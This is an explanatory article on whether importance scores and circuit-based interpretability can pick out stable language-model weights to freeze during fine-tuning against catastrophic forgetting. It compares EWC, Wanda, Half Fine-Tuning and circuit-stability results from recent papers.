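# Can interpretability find stable, important weights to protect during fine-tuning?

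## What would protecting part of a model during fine-tuning require?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets its weights, the numbers that together with the input determine its output, and the largest current models have more than a trillion of them. Developers first train a model on a large body of general text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) to teach it a language, a body of facts or a way of answering. By default, fine-tuning can change any weight, including those that earlier abilities depend on, and the model often gets worse at tasks the new data doesn't cover. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

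One proposed remedy is to find the weights that an ability depends on, freeze them and train the rest. Interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, seems the obvious way to find those weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the terms that much interpretability work uses to describe them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer applies a linear map to this vector, computes something from the output and adds the result back to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to each other only through it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

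Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the residual stream at some tokens to the stream at another. The heads' outputs are added together, so researchers can study each head as a separate unit with its own weights. An MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer) processes each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream.

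An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. A neuron late in the model therefore receives a mixture of everything written to the stream before it. If training changes an early layer, the late neuron's input changes too, even if its own weights stay the same.

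### Fine-tuning and forgetting

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. The loss $L$ is high when the model assigns those answers low probability. Each training step changes the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

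Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning with RL on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They found that RL preserved more of the models' old abilities for a similar gain on the new task, and they attribute this to RL training on answers that the model itself currently produces. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same difference. They also found that models forgot more the further their outputs on the new task shifted from the original model's.

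Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small addition to it, giving $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the addition has under 1% as many trainable numbers as the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and notes that one server can hold many of these additions for the same base model. The addition can still damage an ability the model already had, because the model computes with $W'$, so keeping $W$ fixed is not enough to protect that ability.

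Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts but weaken its other abilities. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its score fell by 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and by 9.4 points on a test of following instructions. Training with LoRA reached 82.3% on the same held-out questions and still lost about nine points on each of the other two tests.

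The SFT loss doesn't measure performance on old tasks, so a step that improves recall of a fictional author can lower the loss even if it hurts MMLU accuracy. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on new facts damaged old facts whose internal representations resembled those of the new ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places. When they built the names from pieces of real ones ("Bergadena"), the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell 39 percentage points after it learned a million new facts. When they used random identifiers as names, the model learned just as many facts, but its accuracy fell by at most 4 points.

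Forgetting matters more as fine-tuning becomes routine. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes producing a new version of its Composer model every five hours from users' interactions. A loss too small to notice in one round could build up over hundreds. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safe behaviour. Mixing the old training data back in helps prevent forgetting, but few people outside the developer have that data.

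### Ways of holding weights still

The most direct way to protect part of a model is to freeze individual weights. Each weight $\theta_i$ gets a mask value $m_i$, 0 if frozen and 1 if trainable, and the training step becomes $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\, \partial L/\partial \theta_i$. One can also freeze larger blocks, such as a neuron, a head, a row or column of a matrix, or a whole layer.

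The shape of the frozen block can matter as much as the choice of weights. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on unlabelled Igbo text while freezing half of the weights in its layers. They chose which half by estimating how much each weight matters to the model's existing abilities in English. The original model scored 0.675 on following English instructions. After training, the score was 0.457 when they froze the single weights rated most important, 0.548 when they froze whole rows and 0.670 when they froze whole columns (all the weights applied to one input feature), with similar results in Igbo. Freezing random columns gave 0.564, well above the score for single weights chosen by importance. Yamaguchi and colleagues say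 columns do better because a frozen column keeps one output of the matrix intact. In the layout they describe, a frozen row does that, so it is still unclear why columns do better.

A softer method penalises change instead of forbidding it. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2,$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is the weight's starting value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With every $F_i$ equal to 1 this pulls all weights back alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes $F_i$ an importance score, so that important weights move less. A very large penalty amounts to freezing.

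The remaining form of protection blocks updates along a direction, meaning a pattern of change spread over many weights. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the directions to protect, then replacing an update $\Delta$ with $(I - UU^\top)\Delta$ removes the part along them and keeps the rest. Ponkshe and colleagues applied this to finished fine-tuning updates, taking their directions from the difference between a model before and after safety training. Projection could in principle protect something that no subset of the weights contains. It suits interpretability methods that find directions, whereas a mask suits those that find neurons.

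### Four conditions

Finding the important weights and protecting them during fine-tuning works only if four things are true, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The ability must depend on a limited part of the weights. If it depends a little on almost all of them, freezing enough to preserve it leaves almost nothing to train. The model must also be able to learn the new task without changing that part, and the invented place names give a reason to doubt this for facts. Kaplan and colleagues model factual recall as a single matrix to which every fact adds a contribution. Learning a new fact then shifts the model's answer about an old subject in proportion to $\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$, the overlap between the internal representations of the two subjects. No weight in such a matrix stores only facts about Milan. The matrix is an idealisation,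 but it correctly predicts which kinds of names cause more forgetting.

A method has to find the part repeatably. Two runs on different samples of text should select much the same weights, or else the selection depends on the sample as well as the model. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) measured this for two importance scores, each computed from 12 short prompts. Across two draws of prompts, the weights selected by the Fisher score, which is based on squared gradients of the loss, had a Jaccard overlap of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap was 0.89 for drift-value, a score that estimates how much a change to each weight would disturb the output. Yet masks from the two scores protected old abilities about equally well in most of Aguilar's tests. A method can evidently be somewhat unrepeatable and still useful, perhaps because protecting any of many different sets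 of weights works. If so, the chosen set would be good enough for engineering, but it would be hard to justify calling it *the* location of the ability.

The protected part has to keep its role as training proceeds. Developers usually compute a mask once, at the start, but training then changes the model around it. When Aguilar recomputed the Fisher score during fine-tuning, the new selection overlapped the previous one by only about 0.5 after 40 passes through the data. On one model, the original Fisher mask was performing clearly worse than the drift-value mask after 160 passes, and recomputing it every 20 passes closed the gap. The other models showed no such gap.

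Finally, freezing the part has to preserve the old ability and leave room to learn the new one. A correct map does not guarantee this. Frozen neurons still compute the same function, but in a transformer, trainable neurons can change their inputs through the shared residual stream. Aguilar tested this in a small image network, where every connection from trainable neurons into frozen ones can be cut. With 70% of the neurons frozen and those connections cut, a well-chosen set kept far more of the old ability than a random one, but it kept less than the random one when the connections were left in place.

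Protection must also leave enough weights trainable for the model to learn. As Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of frozen weights from zero to 87.5%, English abilities generally improved and Igbo abilities generally declined. Scores on an Igbo knowledge test dropped sharply once the share passed 37.5%.

### Judging whether protection worked

Any test of protection has to report both retention (performance on the old tasks after fine-tuning) and acquisition (performance on the new one), because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. In the experiment with the fictional authors, one method that ignores the hardest tokens in the training data lost nothing on the general tests, but its accuracy on the authors rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%.

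Kaplan and colleagues' results with real facts from Wikipedia show how misleading this can be. They trained different parts of a 1.5-billion-weight model, or all of it with a penalty, and measured how many new facts it learned and how many old ones it could still recall.

| What was trained, and how | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| MLP output matrices only | 9% | 92% |
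| MLP input matrices only | 24% | 88% |
| All MLP weights | 94% | 78% |
| Everything | 95% | 78% |
| Everything, moderate EWC penalty | 95% | 83% |
| Everything, strong EWC penalty | 44% | 87% |
| Everything, penalty on changed outputs | 93% | 91% |

The frozen models kept the old facts largely because they had not learned the new ones, as Kaplan and colleagues say, so the right-hand column alone doesn't show that the MLP layers store the facts or that freezing them protects those facts. Strengthening the EWC penalty also increased retention by reducing how much the model learned. Only the last row, where the penalty applies to the model's outputs and not to its weights, combines high acquisition with high retention. Attention-only training is still a reasonable choice for a developer who wants the model to learn a question format and no new facts, since the model trained this way answered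 95% of the already familiar training questions correctly.

A fair comparison therefore holds acquisition roughly equal and then measures retention. It should also include the simplest alternatives. Lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but in Prashant and colleagues' test it brought accuracy on the fictional authors to only 65.8%, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that low rates need many more training steps. Prashant and colleagues' own method, which lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls, reached 83.3% on the fictional authors with no average drop on the general tests. It selects no weights, so it is a strong baseline for any method that needs a map of which weights to protect.

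The other essential comparison is with a random subset of equal size. Freezing any weights limits how far the model can move, so it will prevent some forgetting whichever weights are chosen. *HFT* (2024) freezes a randomly chosen half of the parameters in each round of fine-tuning and finds that the results hold up regardless of which half is frozen. The random subset should match the chosen one in arrangement as well as number, since a thousand scattered weights constrain training differently from a thousand weights in whole columns. If the method protects directions instead of individual weights, the comparison should be with a random set of directions.

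Freezing random weights gives much of the benefit of freezing chosen ones. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments across five languages, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the 7-billion-weight model's performance on English chat and instruction tests by 34.1%. Freezing random columns cut the loss to 18.2%, and freezing chosen columns cut it to 5.9%, so more than half of the benefit came from freezing columns at all. Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B and measured retention as the lowest score on three multiple-choice tests. Retention fell from 0.577 to 0.263, about what guessing would give. Freezing the attention layers raised it to 0.356. Also freezing a random 35% of the MLP weights raised it to 0.426, and choosing that 35% by drift-value raised it to 0.502. Acquisition stayed at 99% throughout. Choosing the weights therefore added about 0.08, roughly as much as freezing a random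 set did, but retention remained below its original level.

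## How are weights chosen for protection without interpreting the model?

Most methods for choosing which weights to protect give each weight an importance score, which estimates how much performance on the old tasks would drop if the weight were changed or removed. These scores come from two older fields. Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, mostly use gradients. Researchers in pruning, who delete weights to make a network smaller, often use activations, the values that flow through the network as it runs. Both kinds of score can be computed from a sample of inputs with a modest number of passes through the model, without working out what any weight does. An interpretability method that takes more work is therefore only worth using here if it protects the old tasks better.

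### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the EWC penalty. Suppose a network has learned task A, ending with weights $\theta^*$, and must now learn task B. Ideally training would minimise $L_A + L_B$, but the data for task A may be gone. EWC replaces $L_A$ with a quadratic approximation around $\theta^*$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the second derivatives $H_{ij}$ give the leading term:

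$$L_A(\theta) \approx L_A(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)(\theta_j - \theta_j^*).$$

There is one $H_{ij}$ for every pair of weights, far too many to store for a language model. EWC keeps only the diagonal terms, one per weight, and estimates them with the Fisher information:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^2\right].$$

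To compute this, one takes an old input $x$, draws an answer $y$ from the model's own predictions, differentiates the log-probability of that answer with respect to weight $i$, squares the result and averages over many inputs and answers. The squaring is essential, because the unsquared gradients average to zero. Putting $F_i$ in place of $H_{ii}$, dropping the constant and adding a strength $\lambda$ gives the loss that EWC minimises:

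$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same formula from Bayes' rule. They treat what the network learned from task A as a prior for task B. EWC approximates that prior with a bell curve for each weight, centred on $\theta_i^*$ and narrower when $F_i$ is larger.

Suppose two weights start at 0, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 1$. The new task's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_i - 1)^2$ for each, so without a penalty both would move to 1. With the penalty, each weight settles where the two gradients cancel, $(\theta_i - 1) + F_i\theta_i = 0$, which gives $\theta_i = 1/(1 + F_i)$. The first weight, which counts as more important because its Fisher value is higher, moves only to 1/11, about 0.09, while the second moves to 1/1.1, about 0.91.

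In this example, EWC raises the old task's loss by about 0.08, whereas moving both weights to 1 would raise it by 5.05. A uniform penalty that allowed the same progress on the new task would leave both weights at 0.35 and raise the old task's loss by 0.63, nearly eight times as much as EWC.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With a uniform penalty, the network kept only some of its ability on the first task and couldn't learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned the second and retained the first. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn. Its total score without EWC never exceeded the equivalent of playing one game at human level. It learned several games with EWC, but scored lower than ten networks each trained on a single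 game.

To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so Fisher values do carry information about importance. But noise confined to changes that the Fisher estimate predicted would have no effect did just as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This error matters because fine-tuning remains free to move those weights.

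Implementations of the Fisher score also vary. The exact version needs a separate gradient for every possible answer, which is practical for ten image classes but not for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A common shortcut is the empirical Fisher, which uses only the answer given in the data. Some popular code libraries also sum the gradients over a batch before squaring, so opposite gradients cancel. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared these versions on five small image tasks learned in sequence. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical one and 83.4% with the batched one. On an easier set of tasks, every version reached about 99%, but the batched one needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. EWC can therefore look useless just because its $\lambda$ was copied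 from an experiment that computed the Fisher differently.

### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduces Synaptic Intelligence, which computes its scores during training, whereas EWC computes its scores after task A is over. When a training step moves weight $i$ by $\Delta\theta_i$, the loss changes by roughly $g_i\,\Delta\theta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. Adding up $-g_i\,\Delta\theta_i$ over the run gives the weight's contribution to the total fall in loss. The method then adjusts for how far the weight moved, so a weight scores highly if a small movement reduced the loss a lot.

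*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that under plain gradient descent, this running total is proportional to the sum of the weight's squared updates. Each weight's score depends only on that weight's own history, so collecting it during training takes little computation. But someone who downloads a finished language model doesn't have that history and can't reconstruct it.

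Memory Aware Synapses (Aljundi et al., 2018) scores the weights of a trained network without using labels. For each input, it computes the gradient of the squared length of the network's output vector with respect to each weight, then averages the gradient's absolute value over all inputs. A weight scores highly if small changes to it alter the output a lot. According to *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), the method adds the scores from all earlier tasks into one total, whereas EWC keeps a separate penalty for each task.

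### Scores from activations

A penalty of this kind takes a lot of memory for a large model. EWC stores a starting value and a Fisher value for every weight, or 14 billion extra numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. A mask needs only one bit per weight, and some pruning methods can compute one without gradients.

The most widely used is Wanda, which Sun and colleagues devised in 2023 for deleting weights from language models. For a layer that computes $Y = WX$, where row $j$ of $X$ holds the values of input $j$ across all the tokens in a sample, the score is

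$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

the size of the weight times the size of its input. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes the layer's output by exactly $s_{ij}$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A weight of 0.1 whose input has size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 2 whose input has size 1 scores only 2.

Fine-tuning shifts weights rather than deleting them, though. Shifting a weight by $\delta$ changes the layer's output by $\delta\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2$, regardless of the weight's size. A tiny weight on a very active input gets a low Wanda score even though changing it would disturb the output a lot. Aguilar's drift-value score leaves out the weight's size for this reason, and it protected old abilities better than Wanda in a direct comparison.

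### Freezing half the weights without a score

*HFT* introduced Half Fine-Tuning, the baseline for all of these scores. In each transformer layer, the method freezes two of the four attention matrices, chosen at random, and one or two of the three MLP matrices, so that half of the weights in the layers stay fixed.

Training Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset cut its average score on three tests of factual knowledge from 22.9 to 14.7. With half the weights frozen, the score fell only to 18.1. The half-frozen model also did slightly better on the general abilities that the training was meant to improve, averaging 42.9 compared with 41.0 for full fine-tuning. When the chat version of the model learned eight tasks in sequence, freezing half the weights reduced the loss of performance on earlier tasks from 10.2% to 5.6% and raised overall performance from 45.7 to 51.3.

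The arrangement of the frozen half made some difference. Freezing every other layer whole brought overall performance on the eight tasks to only 47.9.

### Scored freezing in recent models

Yamaguchi and colleagues call their column-freezing method Source-Shielded Updates. They run 500 examples of the model's original instruction data through the model, compute a Wanda score for each weight and add up the scores in each column. A column's score is therefore the size of its input times the combined size of its weights. They then freeze the highest-scoring half of the columns in every matrix.

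Training the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 on 200 million tokens of a new language cut its English chat and instruction scores by 32.3%, averaged over five languages. Half Fine-Tuning reduced the drop to 15.1%, protecting random columns reduced it to 16.0%, and protecting the chosen columns reduced it to 4.7%. The model still learned the new languages about as well as with full fine-tuning. Protecting columns chosen by weight size alone left a drop of 21.7%, worse than choosing at random, so the useful information seems to come from the inputs.

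The choice of data-based score made little difference. In tests on the 7-billion-weight model with Igbo, average losses on English tasks were 4.0% with Wanda, 3.5% with Fisher scores and 4.3% with SparseGPT, another pruning method, compared with 13.5% for random columns. Swapping the model's own instruction data for a public dataset changed the results very little. Interpretability methods therefore have a strong baseline to beat, since several scores that need little compute already preserve most of what the model would otherwise lose.

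*Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) adds a term for what happens after the layer. If weight $W_{ij}$ changes by $\Delta$, neuron $i$'s input changes by $\Delta$ times $h_j$, the activation that the weight multiplies. Multiplying that change by $\lVert J_i \rVert$, the sensitivity of the model's final output to neuron $i$, gives the approximate change in the output. Because $\Delta$ is unknown, the paper substitutes the weight's own size, so the score is $\lVert J_i \rVert \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$. The method needs no old training data, because it computes the scores from 64 texts that the model generates when given random tokens. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with one computed from real text.

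They tested the method on models that read both images and text. One was NVILA-Lite, which has 2 billion weights. They trained it to classify pictures from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects. The model averaged 62.3 on six older tests before this training, and the table shows its average afterwards.

| Share of weights trained | Random weights frozen | Highest-scoring weights frozen |
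|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 13.8 |

Accuracy on the new task was between 90.5% and 92.6% in every row. The score helped most, by 8 to 10 points, when half to three-quarters of the weights were trained. But training fewer weights was the best way to preserve the old abilities. When 10% were trained, random freezing recovered about 41 of the 48.5 points that full fine-tuning lost, and using the score recovered two more. A developer probably couldn't freeze 90% of the model for a harder new task, such as learning Igbo, so a good score would be more useful there.

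*AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) chooses weights using only activations. It measures how strongly each output of a matrix responds to 200 sample inputs and freezes the rows that produce the most active 30% of outputs. The paper applies this method to LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-weight model for images and text, and trains only some of the attention matrices and the module that feeds images into the language model. After training on questions about diagrams, the model's average score on four older tests fell from 61.1 to 60.1. Freezing random rows gave 49.9, and choosing rows by weight size gave 58.5, with almost the same accuracy on the new task.

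This is the largest advantage over random freezing in any of these experiments, but it is hard to interpret. When Liao and colleagues froze only the most active 1% of rows, the average was still 58.4. Either a tiny number of rows accounts for most of the forgetting, or the run with random rows differed in some other way. A run with none of those rows frozen would help show which is true. The score also failed to protect the MLP layers. When these were trainable, performance on the old tests fell below 30 even with the most active rows frozen.

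Liao and colleagues repeated the selection with different samples and found that the results barely changed. They take this as evidence that the chosen rows are a stable property of the model, but different sets of rows could work equally well, so establishing stability would require comparing the sets themselves.

All of these methods assume that low-scoring weights can learn the new task. Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, tested this by using Wanda scores to choose which weights to train. They trained about 21 million of Llama 3 8B's weights on arithmetic problems, with one run per setting. Training the weights with the lowest Wanda scores gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, close to the 74.9% from full fine-tuning. But randomly chosen weights reached 77.8%, and the smallest weights, chosen without looking at activations, reached 79.0%. The smallest weights also did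 better than those with the lowest Wanda scores on a 1-billion-weight model. So unimportant weights can learn a new task, but a low Wanda score is not a particularly good sign that a weight will learn well. These tests measured only arithmetic, so they don't show whether training low-scoring weights spares the model's other abilities.

### What the scores leave out

An importance score measures how much a weight matters on a sample of data, but not what the weight does. Yamaguchi and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model lost 10.4% of its score on a programming test after training on the new languages with the chosen columns frozen, compared with 49.7% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that the frozen columns carry general functions such as logic and reasoning. That may be right, but freezing random columns also reduced the loss, to about 26%, and the importance scores don't show whether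 a column serves logic or, say, English grammar.

A developer can target a particular behaviour by choosing the data used to compute the scores, as some researchers do when they use Fisher scores to protect safe behaviour. This targeting is imprecise because scores computed on arithmetic problems, for example, will also pick out the weights that the model needs to process the question.

A weight's importance score can be extreme and highly repeatable without showing what the weight does. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied single weights whose removal wrecks a model. Setting a few of them to zero in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 4,400-fold. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activation on all 1,000 text samples. When they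 trained only the 4,096 largest weights, which they treated as candidates for this role, accuracy on a science test fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%. This is a reason to leave the largest weights alone during fine-tuning.

EWC and Wanda also ignore interactions between weights. EWC drops every $H_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$, and Wanda scores each weight as if it were the only one to change. Suppose an output is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, both inputs always equal 1, and the old loss is half the squared change in the output. If the weights change by $a$ and $b$, the true loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a + b)^2$, but the diagonal approximation gives $\frac{1}{2}a^2 + \frac{1}{2}b^2$. The approximation gives a loss of 1 whether the weights move by 1 in opposite directions, where the true loss is 0, or both increase by 1, where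 it is 2. If a thousand such weights change by the same amount, the approximation understates the loss by a factor of a thousand.

Training tends to produce the second kind of change. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to input $j$, so weights that receive similar inputs get similar updates. Ilin and colleagues write out the terms missing from Wanda. Each pair of weights feeding the same output contributes the product of the two weights times the overlap between their inputs. Recovering those terms requires knowing which weights act together, and a list of separate scores doesn't include that information.

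## Do circuit analyses pick out a definite set of components?

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carry out a task together. Finding one might show how components act jointly, which importance scores don't. But separate analyses of the same ability often return quite different circuits, which makes it unclear which one a developer should try freezing.

### How researchers find a circuit

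Subject-verb agreement is a common test case. After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should prefer "are" to "is". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node, because each node reads the sum of everything that earlier nodes wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights still used in much of this work, has 32,491 edges.

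To find out which edges matter, researchers pair the clean prompt with a corrupted one that calls for the other answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". They also choose a metric $M$, here the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. Activation patching then tests an edge in three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt and record $M$.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
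3. Run the clean prompt again, but give $v$ the corrupted output of $u$ and leave the rest of its input alone.

For example, if $M$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the edge was carrying information about number, and its effect is 0.2. The circuit includes every edge whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

This takes a separate run for every edge and every pair of prompts, so most automated methods estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of a loss $L = -M$ with respect to $v$'s input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge. The estimate fails where the gradient is near zero. If the model gives "are" such a high probability that a small change to the edge makes no difference, the edge scores near zero, even if replacing its whole activation would change the answer.

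Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts' input embeddings. Five steps ($m = 5$) were enough. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, and drops any that no longer lie on a path from input to output.

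The remaining check is faithfulness. The researcher runs the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit held at its corrupted activation. If the full model scores $b$ on the clean prompt and $b'$ on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores $c$, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}.$$

With $b = 0.6$, $b' = -0.5$ and $c = 0.4$, this gives 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On subject-verb agreement, plain EAP produced useless circuits at sizes below 1,000 edges, partly because it underrated the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG did not underrate that edge.

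### From components to weights

Even a perfectly faithful circuit identifies parts of a graph rather than individual weights. The graph treats each MLP layer as one node, and an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 4.7 million weights. Edges have no weights of their own. For example, a head in the tenth layer has a query matrix that helps determine which tokens it attends to. That matrix can receive input from 118 earlier sources, and the same 49,152 weights process all of it. If a circuit includes three of those 118 edges, no subset of the matrix serves only those three. A developer could freeze the whole matrix or none of it, but couldn't use the circuit to choose a part of it to freeze.

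A circuit with a faithfulness score of 1 could still fail after fine-tuning, even if its weights are frozen. The faithfulness test replaces activations outside the circuit with ones that the original model produced on a similar prompt, but fine-tuning changes the components outside the circuit in ways that the test doesn't cover.

### How much the circuit depends on data and settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much that estimate varies. They first computed exact patching effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the greater-than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. In the indirect-object task, it reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then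 gives something to someone, but the sentence stops before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary".

The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. So an edge does matter more for some prompts than for others, and EAP's gradient estimates add noise to that variation.

They then tested whole circuits found with EAP-IG. They made 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They found a circuit for each sample and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. If two circuits of 100 edges share 60, they contain 140 different edges in total, and the index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

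Averaged over models and tasks, the index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. For two circuits of 100 edges, 0.561 would mean about 72 shared edges and 0.8 about 89. The averages hide large differences:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
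| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

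The perfect scores in the last row come from a circuit with a single edge. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should score at least 0.8 under bootstrap resampling to be called stable, and only the single-edge circuit does.

Surprisingly, bootstrap samples, which reuse the original prompts, gave less consistent circuits than entirely new datasets. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse at reproducing the model's behavior. On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% with new datasets. Something besides the resampling probably differed between the two experiments, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is hard to interpret. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters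 of prompts or more in both experiments, so their overlap is weak evidence about how stable a working circuit would be.

Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. On the greater-than task, one choice of settings for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a circuit of 28 edges. Taking the median score across prompts instead of the sum, and patching with corrupted activations instead of average ones, gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither is preferable on accuracy. On the indirect-object task, an EAP-IG circuit and one from a cruder gradient method shared only one edge (an index of 0.071). The circuit also depended on how the researchers corrupted the prompts. When they added random noise to the token vectors, the circuit changed with the amount of noise.

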